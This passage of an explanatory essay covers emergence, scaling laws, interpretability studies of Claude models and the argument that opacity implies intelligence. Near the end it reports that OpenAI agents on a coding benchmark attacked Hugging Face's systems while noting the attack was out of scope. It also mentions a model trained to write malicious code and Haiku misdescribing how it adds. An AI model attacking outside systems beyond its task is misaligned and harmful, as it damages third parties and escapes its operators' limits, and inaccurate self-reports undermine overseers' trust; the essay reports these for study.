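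The closest equivalent for program writing is the small model that Jin and Rinard trained on Karel programs, which kept an internal record of where the robot was. This is some evidence of compression. To meet the standard fully, researchers would also have to show that the record is simpler than a collection of special cases and that the model uses it when writing code. Evidence for the other conditions is thinner. Benchmark curves show how scores change with scale but not how the network is organised. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. This fits criticality, but the models were small and the task was not programming. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games suggests generalisation, but a high score can't show that a compact internal description produced it.

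By this standard, it is an open question whether program writing is emergent. To show convincingly that it is, researchers might look for a few variables inside a model that represent an app's rules, such as whether a missed day resets a user's streak. They would then need to predict the model's code from those variables and change the code by altering them.

Krakauer and colleagues use an even stricter standard for "emergent intelligence". They say that a calculator is capable without being intelligent, and that intelligence means doing more with less, by finding a few ideas that solve many problems. This is close to François Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. For example, they say that a sentence of instruction can give a person an insight that would otherwise take long training, and that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model. The experiments with exchanged symbols come close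 to demonstrating it. After reading rules under which + meant subtract, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of short programs right. But those experiments measured only the model's answers, and Krakauer and colleagues are interested in whether instruction reorganises the model internally.

### Whether the word explains anything

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), written before any of these models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people offer "emergence" as an explanation when it predicts nothing. If the word means that high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of smaller parts, it applies to everything larger than a quark, so calling intelligence emergent doesn't distinguish it from a market crash. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as when someone says that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms and then gives the equations.

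He suggests deleting the word "emergent" from "program writing is an emergent ability of large networks" and seeing what changes. With or without the word, the sentence doesn't help anyone predict whether the next model will ask about streaks, or which bugs it will leave in the code. Calling the ability emergent doesn't explain how it works.

The forum post *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling a phenomenon "emergent" adds the information that the whole has a property its parts lack, and that this property arises from how the parts interact. The word is useful for distinguishing a traffic jam that forms because many drivers each brake slightly too hard from one with an obvious local cause, such as a crash.

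Calling an ability emergent can rule out the possibility that the answers were stored in advance. Ned Block's imaginary lookup table already contains every answer in full, so a program retrieved from it would not be emergent. If a language model's programs result from the interaction of billions of parameters, none of which stores a program such as a habit tracker, then the model differs from the table in an important way. But this is still a very broad claim, and Yudkowsky can reply that it doesn't explain how the parameters produce a program.

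Yudkowsky's complaint is weaker against Wei and colleagues, who used "emergent" to label a pattern and admitted that they had few convincing explanations for it. Their claim that the pattern can't be predicted from smaller models was also specific enough for others to test. The multiplied-accuracy formula meets Yudkowsky's standard better than the word "emergent" does, because changing its inputs gives a new prediction. If the app needs twenty steps instead of ten, for example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time should succeed on 12% of requests instead of 35%.

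## How much is known about why language models work

The multiplied-accuracy formula takes a model's accuracy on each step as given. To say where that accuracy comes from, researchers have to explain the model itself, and how well they can do that depends on what they want explained. Scientific understanding of these models comes in four grades:

- The recipe: what developers do to produce a model.
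- Average performance: how well a model of a given size will predict text.
- Mechanisms: which calculations inside a trained model produce a particular answer.
- Theory: why training arrives at calculations that also work on new problems.

Developers know the recipe completely. Knowledge gets thinner with each step down the list.

### The recipe

Nothing about the training process is hidden, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out. A developer chooses the design of the network, the data, the error that training should reduce, and a rule for adjusting the parameters. The simplest such rule is

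$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ stands for the parameters after $t$ adjustments, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the rate at which the error changes as each parameter changes, and $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. Suppose one parameter is 0.50, raising it would increase the error at a rate of 2, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Its next value is $0.50 - 0.01 \times 2 = 0.48$. Training repeatedly updates every parameter at once in this way. Developers use more elaborate versions of the rule, but they write every step in code and can record every number it produces.

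Companies keep much of the recipe for their best models secret, but the people who do have it can't explain the result either.

Developers also can't fully explain why their training methods work. In MIT Technology Review's 2024 article *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, says that people try all sorts of tricks, some of which matter and some of which probably don't. Simon and colleagues say that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. One recent exception is that developers can tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and use them on a large one, which saves a lot of expensive trial and error.

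### Average performance

Developers can predict a model's average error on text before they train it. The best-known formula for this comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants that researchers measure. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and endless data, since nobody can be sure what follows "My favourite colour is". The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data.

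Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69, $A$ at 406.4, $\alpha$ at 0.34, $B$ at 410.7 and $\beta$ at 0.28. Doubling the size of the network therefore cuts the second term by 21% and leaves the third unchanged. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which gives a loss of 1.99 under the formula. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same amount of computation. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which did turn out to be the better model. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token.

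Formulas like this one are called scaling laws. They are fitted to measurements, and nobody has yet derived them from the way training works. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted this one to the same runs in 2024 and got noticeably different constants. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits accurately for decades before Newton explained them. They list predicting scaling laws from theory as an open problem.

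A scaling law also doesn't predict which tokens a model will get right. A developer could know the next model's loss to two decimal places and still not know whether its reply will include a question about what happens to a streak when the user is ill. Newer forecasts extend the idea to scores on programming tests, but the results are mixed, as the debate over emergent abilities showed.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

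To answer a question like that, researchers would have to know what the model calculates. They can read all its parameters and record what every component does with a given prompt, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, these numbers don't amount to an explanation, and they don't help anyone predict the response to a new prompt.

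Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which calculations a network performs. Most of the network's own components respond to several unrelated things, so they are a poor place to start. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, trained a substitute network to imitate parts of the original using features. A feature is an artificial component that is inactive most of the time and often responds to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph showing which features raised or lowered the activity of which others as the next token was computed.

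Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. A graph of a substitute network may not match the original, so they tested their graphs by changing activity inside Haiku itself. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with Austin, and the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, Haiku answered Sacramento.

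For the prompt "36+59=", the graph showed two calculations running side by side:

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers, and others to their exact last digits.
2. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 becomes active. It activates a feature for a sum near 92.
3. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 becomes active. It activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.
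4. The two results together favour 95, the number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92.

The rough path's estimate only has to be less than five away from the true sum to identify the right answer, provided the last digit is correct. For the last digit, the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as most people have.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph showed nothing like this method, even when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned what people say about sums from training text full of explanations, and it learned to add through whatever adjustments reduced the error.

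People also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision. When someone asks a model why the habit tracker it wrote resets a streak after one missed day, the answer may be a good reason for the rule but have had no part in producing it.

The adding features were also active in unexpected places, where no sum was written out. The one for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to produce the year of publication. Counting 36 volumes on from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Finding this one feature therefore helps explain several of the model's behaviours.

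### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These were mostly short prompts they had chosen themselves, so the share for ordinary use could well be lower. They say that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute network doesn't match the original perfectly, and the method doesn't explain an important part of the calculation. It takes as given the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

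Reading these graphs is also slow. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and each graph covers a single token. A 1,000-token program would therefore take six months to a year of full-time work. Many of the tokens, such as closing brackets, would be uninteresting, but researchers would still have to identify them.

Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts changed to take over its job. This makes it harder to tell whether a part matters, because the obvious test is to switch it off and look for an effect. Researchers have also found models using different procedures for slight variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. An explanation of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 may therefore not apply when the same sum is worded differently.

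### Reading unspoken steps

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a cheaper way to see some of a model's intermediate steps. A network passes a long list of numbers, $h$, from layer to layer. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

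$J_\ell$ measures how much a small change to the numbers at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ alters the final layer's numbers at that token or a later one, $t'$, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts. The final layer's numbers determine which token the model produces, so $J_\ell$ gives, for every word in the vocabulary, a direction in which to push the numbers at layer $\ell$ to make that word more likely, now or later. Researchers can also take the numbers at some point in a real calculation and rank words by how closely those numbers line up with each word's direction. This gives a list of words the model was in some sense ready to produce.

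The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it contained "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of Opus 4.5's list in successive layers, followed by the answer, 49.

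These directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Yet removing the strongest of them severely impaired Sonnet 4.5's performance on questions that need a step the model doesn't write down, while hardly affecting its performance on multiple-choice questions or its judgments of whether a text is positive or negative. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to hold steps internally if it writes them down. That would help programming agents, which write down a great deal.

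The method misses much of the rest. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage so that its lines break at the right width, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. No character count appeared in the list while it did this, and tampering with the directions for numbers didn't affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the count, the number appeared in the list, and the same tampering changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The model had been using the information in a form that the method couldn't read. Much of the routine work of writing code, such as matching brackets and indenting lines, may also rely on information in such a form.

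Anthropic invited outside scientists to respond. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues mostly praise the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The most useful response for judging the method is by Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing similar research at Google DeepMind. He repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download, and got the core results. This matters a lot because outsiders can't examine Claude's internals to check what Anthropic reports.

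Nanda also points out that the new method finds the variables in a calculation but not the algorithm that works on them. For example, it can show that 21 and 42 were present without showing how the model multiplied. He expects it to miss some important concepts, partly because it can find only those that correspond to a single token, and to falsely detect others. In some of his prompts on Qwen, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. The simpler explanation for those cases is that the two have similar directions, so changing one partly changes the other. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Claude and found that the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than the answer did. The simpler explanation does not easily account for that result, but it may still hold for some prompts and models.

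The paper's title refers to the global workspace, a theory of how information becomes conscious in the human brain. Others doubt this comparison, but their doubts have little bearing on whether the method finds real steps in a calculation.

### What this work says about writing programs

Neither of these Anthropic studies follows a model from a request to a finished program, and both touch on programming only briefly. Haiku correctly completed the line of test code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. Its features for 4 plus 5 promoted the answer 9 by default, but other features that responded to the expression's form made the model treat 9 as an intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues' word lists showed that Sonnet 4.5 registered a bug in code it was reading. In a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

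Jin and Rinard's tiny model, which kept track of a robot's position, is closer to the subject, but it works in a toy programming language. Evidence about how a large model chooses a database table, keeps to that choice across 40 files, or chooses a rule for streaks would be much more valuable. Researchers could look for it by adapting the experiment with spiders and ants. Just before a model writes the code for a missed day, they could find the directions in its activations for "reset" and "forgive", swap them, and see whether the app changes. If it did, they would know one of the variables behind a default, but not why the model chose that value.

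### Why training finds solutions that generalise

A model that had only memorised its training text would be useless for new requests. Training so often produces something better, and explaining why is the hardest of the four questions. Traditional statistical theory seemed to rule this result out.

A straight line drawn through scattered points may miss some of them, but a wiggly enough curve can pass through every one and then be badly wrong about the next, which is called overfitting. Models with more parameters can produce wigglier curves, so statisticians expected the error on new data to fall as models grew, reach a low point and then rise. In 2018, Belkin and his colleagues found that in some models the error fell, rose, and then fell again as the models got bigger. Researchers call this double descent.

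A case with two parameters shows how surplus parameters can be harmless. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and the answer 2. Any pair of parameters that adds up to 2 fits this example perfectly, including (1, 1) and (100, −98). For a new example with inputs 1 and 0, the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts 100. If training starts with both parameters at zero, it always ends at (1, 1), because the error depends on both parameters in the same way, so training adjusts them equally.

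Belkin suspects that something similar happens in large networks. The smoothest curve through the data is often the one that works on new data, and a bigger model can produce more curves, so it is more likely to find that one. Alicia Curth, who studies statistics at Cambridge, thinks the puzzle comes from using the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity. She and her colleagues argued in 2023 that with a better measure, the results fit classical statistics. The two-parameter example supports her view, because the parameters always move together and the model behaves as if it had only one.

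Double descent may not be the main puzzle for language models. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so it did not have more parameters than it needed to fit its data. Researchers still need to explain how learning to predict those tokens enabled it to handle requests nobody had written before.

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI discovered a second oddity by accident, according to MIT Technology Review. They were training small models to add, but the models memorised the sums they saw and failed on new ones. When the researchers left some runs going for days instead of hours, they came back to find models that could add. This sudden late success, called grokking, is odd because one would expect further training on the same examples to achieve nothing once a model has learned them perfectly. In 2023 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues argued that grokking and double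 descent are two aspects of one phenomenon, but Langosco told the magazine that there was no consensus about what was going on.

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious recent claim, that a theory of deep learning is emerging and will resemble mechanics, the part of physics that deals with forces and motion. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, as in the two-parameter example above. They also cite results for infinitely wide networks, a simplification much like imagining that a gas has infinitely many molecules, as well as scaling laws and the discovery that quite different networks often end up with similar internal representations.

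This is good evidence that training has regularities for a theory to explain, but weaker evidence that the theory will arrive, and the same paper calls present understanding "primitive". Simon and colleagues want the theory to describe coarse averages, and they compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. A complete theory might predict how fast a network learns and how large its errors will be, but a user who wanted to know why a particular model dropped a forty-day streak would still need someone to examine that model.

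### What it means for understanding to lag

How far understanding lags behind ability depends on when one starts counting. GPT-3 could already add three-digit numbers fairly reliably in 2020, and Anthropic published its trace of two-digit addition in March 2025, about five years later. Others had published partial accounts of arithmetic in between. The lag is only five months if one counts from the release of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model Anthropic traced.

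Another way to judge how much is known is to compare what models can do with how much of it researchers have explained. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026, METR had reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

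The largest calculations traced in the Anthropic studies are about the size of a three-step sum or the second line of a couplet. In the couplet, features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active in Haiku before it began the line. A person might need ten seconds for the sum. A sixteen-hour task is nearly 6,000 times as long, so one could say that models' ability is that far ahead of our understanding of them.

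That number is close to meaningless. METR's figure is a success rate over a collection of tasks, whereas a trace shows how the model produced one answer. The time a person needs is also a poor guide to how much a model has to calculate, because the network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whether the token completes a difficult sum or the phrase "thank you very". Explanations also can't be added up like hours. The feature for 6 plus 9 is a small part of the explanation for many tasks, including some nobody has traced. But explaining every token in a program separately might not explain why the program is designed as it is.

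Long tasks are in one respect easier to follow than sums, because an agent that works for hours leaves a record in ordinary language of its reasoning, its commands and their results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes one agent's written reasoning, which included the observations that the attack was outside the intended scope and that other agents were doing it too. Investigators could not have learned that so quickly by tracing the model's features. But the record was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable, and Haiku's account of its own addition is a reason not to take written reasoning at face value.

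A fairer measure would be how well researchers can predict what a model will do, since predicting its behavior is part of understanding it. Two groups could take the same 100 vague requests and predict which rule the model will choose for each, or whether it will ask for clarification. One group would see only the model's earlier programs, and the other could also use every tool for looking inside the model. If the first group got 70 right and the second got 72, the tools would have added only two correct predictions. Repeating the test each year would show whether the predictions were improving.

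Without such a test, experts' impressions differ. Simon and colleagues think the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that interpretability was well ahead of where it had been five years earlier. Both can be right, because the models have changed faster than the tools for studying them.

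### Whether the models are well enough understood already

The people who build these models say they know little about how they work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei described this lack of understanding as essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. Belkin told MIT Technology Review that his theory had seemed to explain the basics until models appeared that could speak 100 languages, and then "it was like, okay, we understand nothing at all". He later co-wrote the *Nature* article arguing that such models have human-level intelligence. This is consistent with his earlier remark, because he judged their intelligence by what they do.

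Engineers improved steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, and farmers grew crops for thousands of years without molecular biology, so "unprecedented" is a little strong. Unlike developers of language models, though, steam engine builders knew what each valve was for. Farming is a closer comparison, since Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Axios that developers grow a model's behaviour more than they design it.

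Some statements of ignorance about AI concern its consequences rather than how it works. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI. The same is true of most important inventions, including ones whose workings are fully understood.

Others think the mystery is exaggerated. Curth says there is still plenty we don't understand about what happens as models get bigger, but that we already have all the mathematics we need to explain it. In objecting to the *Nature* article, Vannacci treats the models' behaviour as already explained. Belkin himself says a language model basically does much the same thing as a Markov chain, a well-understood statistical device that picks the next item in a sequence using fixed probabilities that depend on what came before.

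That description is accurate but explains little. A Markov chain needs a probability for each possible next token after each possible context, and a table of these would be far too large to store, like the list in Block's machine. The model must calculate the probabilities in a much more compact way, and researchers are trying to find out how. Belkin similarly finds it shocking that this approach can learn language at all.

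Curth's point is better, because it distinguishes lacking an explanation from lacking the means to find one. Physicists know the equations that govern the air but still can't predict whether it will rain in three weeks. If she is right, language models involve no new law of nature, but that wouldn't explain why the model chose a database that can't record eight glasses of water.

### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

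For Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, the lag is permanent. The argument compares language models with expert systems, the leading kind of AI in the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down what they said as rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then consider meningitis". The argument runs as follows:

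1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of rules, readable by people, that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

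Cheng concludes that what makes a language model valuable is exactly the part that readable rules can't capture.

The argument changes the meaning of "expert system" between its third and fourth steps. In the third, the term covers any complete set of rules, whatever its length or origin. The evidence for the fourth is the history of the systems people actually built. Cheng explains that these fell short because specialists know more than they can put into words, so interviews recovered only the shallowest part of their knowledge. Rules that researchers extracted from a trained model wouldn't depend on what specialists could say, so the failure of the earlier systems doesn't show that these rules would fail too. The fourth step could rule out every possible set of rules only by assuming what the argument is supposed to prove.

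Whether a language model can be explained by readable rules also depends on what "readable" means. A model's parameters, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them, are already a complete set of rules for its behaviour. Each rule is readable on its own, but nobody could read a trillion of them. If an explanation has to be short enough for one person to take in, then a large operating system can't be explained either, even though people wrote every line of it. Cheng adds that models are continuous, while language and logic are discrete, but computers store each parameter with a fixed number of bits, so models are discrete too.

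According to Cheng, a model could not explain itself either, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem concerns what such a system can prove. Complete self-description is possible, as shown by short programs that print their own code.

Even without these problems, the argument would show only that the rules don't capture some of what a model does, not that they miss everything valuable. The case of the journal *Polymer* partly supports Cheng. Lindsey and colleagues explained how Haiku gets from a 6 and a 9 to a 5, a sum any expert system could have done. They have not explained the more impressive part, how it detects in the middle of a list of references that the next number calls for a sum, and they describe this as a challenge for future work. So far, researchers have had most success with the parts that people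 could already write rules for. This may only mean that they started with the easy parts, as most sciences do.

Cheng does support a more modest claim, citing a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs. This limits what interpretability can achieve, but scientists accept explanations that fail in some cases, and Cheng agrees that partial, local ones are worth having. For example, someone who knows that models tend to choose the most common convention can predict most of the habit trackers they will build. The rule will fail for some requests, perhaps one from a nurse on night shifts whose day doesn't end at midnight, and then she or a researcher will have to look more closely.

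## Whether opacity makes the models magical or intelligent

For Cheng, the missing explanation shows where the models' value lies. Others take it to show what the models are. If nobody can say how a sentence about habits turns into a working app, they feel, something extraordinary must be happening inside. The usual word for this gap is opacity: the lack of an explanation, open to people, of how a system produces a given result. Spelled out, the argument from opacity goes like this:

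1. Language models do things that used to take human intelligence, such as writing a program to order.
2. Nobody can explain how they do it.
3. If something does what used to take intelligence and nobody can explain how, it is either close to magic or intelligent itself.
4. So language models are close to magic, or they are intelligent.

The first premise is true of programming. The second is largely true, since researchers have traced only small calculations in a few models. The third is the doubtful one, and people seldom state it.

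### Two senses of "magic"

In 1968 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published what became known as his third law in the journal *Science*: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." The law is about what an observer can tell, so someone unprepared for such a technology may be unable to distinguish it from magic even though the two are different.

In *LLMs are weird, man*, a 2025 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein interprets Clarke's remark about technology and magic as being about people who encounter another civilisation's machines. He mentions an episode of *Star Trek* in which a pre-industrial people see a starship crew's equipment at work and conclude that the captain is a god. Language models, he writes, are the first technology from his own society that felt like magic to him. By this he means that he has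 no idea how they work, not that they do wonders.

Something can be wonderful, unexplained, or both, and often it is only one of these. An airliner does something wonderful that engineers can explain. A habit tracker is an ordinary app, yet nobody can fully explain how a language model wrote this one. The argument from opacity starts from the premises that the models do something wonderful and that nobody can fully explain how. Its conclusion suggests a power beyond ordinary causes, which neither premise supports, even when both are true of the same machine.

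### Whether this ignorance differs in kind

Hochstein admits that he would struggle to explain how a zipper works, but he could learn from people who know. He also often writes about large engineered systems that nobody understands as a whole. He claims that our ignorance of language models is different in kind from both kinds of ignorance. He can explain exactly how a computer stores the number two, but not how Claude or a brain represents it.

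Hundreds of engineers each know part of a bank's payment system. The parts can interact in surprising ways, but somebody wrote each one for a purpose, so an engineer can trace a failed payment to a line that a colleague can explain. Nobody gave any of a language model's parameters a purpose, so when the model drops a streak, its developers can't ask a colleague why and have to study it much as biologists study an organism.

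Calling the models "different in kind" still claims too much if it means that effort won't help us understand them. Hochstein contrasts them with technology that he could in principle understand if he put in the work. Anthropic's researchers did that work on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features that respond to a number's last digit, which is at least the start of an answer to his question about the number two. He also writes that engineers had never before built systems in a way that left the engineers without a fundamental understanding of how the systems work. An electronic circuit from the 1990s, described below, is a small counterexample. The models are unusual mainly because of how this ignorance arose and because so many people now rely on something with this history.

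### How an explanation changes the verdict

The idea that opacity affects whether people see intelligence predates the field of artificial intelligence. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing wrote that we judge something's behaviour to be intelligent "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a machine is intelligent because one had found out its rules. In 1952 he applied the same idea to brains, remarking that anyone who could see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain would regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking.

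Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, reads these remarks as a theory of what intelligence is. On this reading, just as an object is red partly because it looks red to normal people in normal light, a thing is intelligent partly because it seems intelligent to suitable observers. Not every observer is suitable, and Turing said that the object's own properties count as well, so intelligence isn't a matter of taste.

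Even if Proudfoot is right, the comparison with colour suggests that an unchanged model wouldn't stop being intelligent just because somebody explained how it works. A single red blood cell looks pale and yellowish under a microscope, but nobody concludes that blood isn't red. Similarly, a researcher studying a graph of a model's features may be looking too closely to judge whether the whole model is intelligent.

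Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the same change of mind from the programmer's side in *ELIZA* (1966). He wrote that once somebody explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curiosity instead of as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted readers to see his own program the same way.

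ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and rearranging the user's sentence. If the sentence contained "I am" followed by some words, a rule could put "How long have you been" in front of those words, whatever they meant. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman says she needs some help, and the program replies, "What would it mean to you if you got some help?" The same rule would turn "I need a habit tracker" into "What would it mean to you if you got a habit tracker?" This is a better clarifying question than many that programming models produce, although ELIZA contained no information about what a habit is. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because people accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. Someone who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" makes the reply seem intelligent by assuming the therapist has a reason for asking.

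AI researchers use the term "AI effect" for this habit of no longer calling a program intelligent once it has been explained. People were right to stop calling ELIZA intelligent, but Weizenbaum's account mixes two reasons for doing so. The first is that the explanation showed that nothing in the program connected the word "boat" with boats. The second is that the program turned out to be "a mere collection of procedures", each easy to follow. Only the first is a good reason, because anything intelligent presumably works by some mechanism.

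Explaining how a system works can also strengthen the case that it is intelligent. Jin and Rinard found that their small model kept track of a robot's position, which made it harder to argue that the model merely strung robot commands together. A trace of a large model writing a habit tracker might show that the model relied only on the association between the word "streak" and a reset, or that it had represented what streaks are for.

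### An evolved circuit that nobody could explain

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). A genetic algorithm proposed many wirings for a chip that software can rewire, tested each on the physical chip, and bred new ones from those that did best. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), this took thousands of generations, and the resulting circuit worked without its own clock or any external components, which an engineer would normally want.

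The final circuit occupied a square of 100 cells, many of which did nothing. A few others weren't connected to the working part, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. Presumably they affected the rest through the physical properties of that particular chip. At the time of the paper, nobody could fully explain how the circuit worked.

The device's own maker couldn't explain it, yet it was plainly not intelligent, since all it could do was tell one tone from another. As in the training of a language model, an automatic procedure kept whatever did better on a test, whether or not anyone could understand it, and opacity is an ordinary by-product of building things this way.

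A defender of the argument can reply that telling two tones apart never took much intelligence, so the circuit satisfies the second premise but not the first. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that plays chess, satisfies both, because playing chess well used to take a great deal of thought and nobody can fully read the program's network. It learned to judge positions by playing against itself, whereas the earlier program Deep Blue judged them largely by rules that its makers worked out with the help of grandmasters. If opacity counted towards intelligence, the fact that AlphaZero is harder to read would be a reason to call it more intelligent than Deep Blue. Some people do think it is more intelligent, but their reason is that it learned the game instead of being told how to play.

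Probability theory gives a more general version of this point. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{intelligent} \mid \text{opaque})}{P(\text{unintelligent} \mid \text{opaque})} = \frac{P(\text{intelligent})}{P(\text{unintelligent})} \times \frac{P(\text{opaque} \mid \text{intelligent})}{P(\text{opaque} \mid \text{unintelligent})}$$

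Opacity is almost no evidence that a large trained network is intelligent, because nearly all such networks are opaque, including ones that only sort photographs. Suppose someone gives a network an even chance of being intelligent, by whatever definition they prefer. If every intelligent network is opaque and 99% of unintelligent ones are, learning that this one is opaque raises the probability from 50% to about 50.3%. Among machines of all kinds, opacity might be a little more informative, because programs that people write by hand are easier to explain and have never built apps from vague requests. But anyone who knows that the system is a large trained network already knows that it isn't one of those programs.

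Concluding by elimination that a language model is intelligent would be reasonable if researchers had checked most of the other explanations. A defender could argue that intelligence is the best explanation left because nobody has shown how a language model manages without it, as we could with ELIZA. After a commission found no trick behind the answers of Clever Hans, a believer could likewise have said that the horse must be doing arithmetic. The right explanation was one that nobody on the commission had thought of.

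### Brains and medicines

People judge a programmer's intelligence by what she does and how fast she learns, and they would still do so if her brain were completely understood. So even the human brain, which is the best example for the argument because it is both opaque and intelligent, doesn't show that opacity makes something intelligent.

The evidence for the opposite inference, that something is unintelligent if it has been explained, is weaker than it looks. There is no known counterexample, because scientists have not fully explained anything that everyone agrees is intelligent. But the only things everyone agrees are intelligent are people and perhaps some animals, and their brains are among the hardest objects to explain. We would therefore have no counterexample yet even if intelligence can be explained.

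Medicines show that something can be opaque without being intelligent. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could say why it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. The explanation didn't change how well aspirin relieved headaches, but it did change what doctors could work out in advance. For example, it showed why aspirin can upset the stomach, because prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining.

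### Whether people who know less find AI more magical

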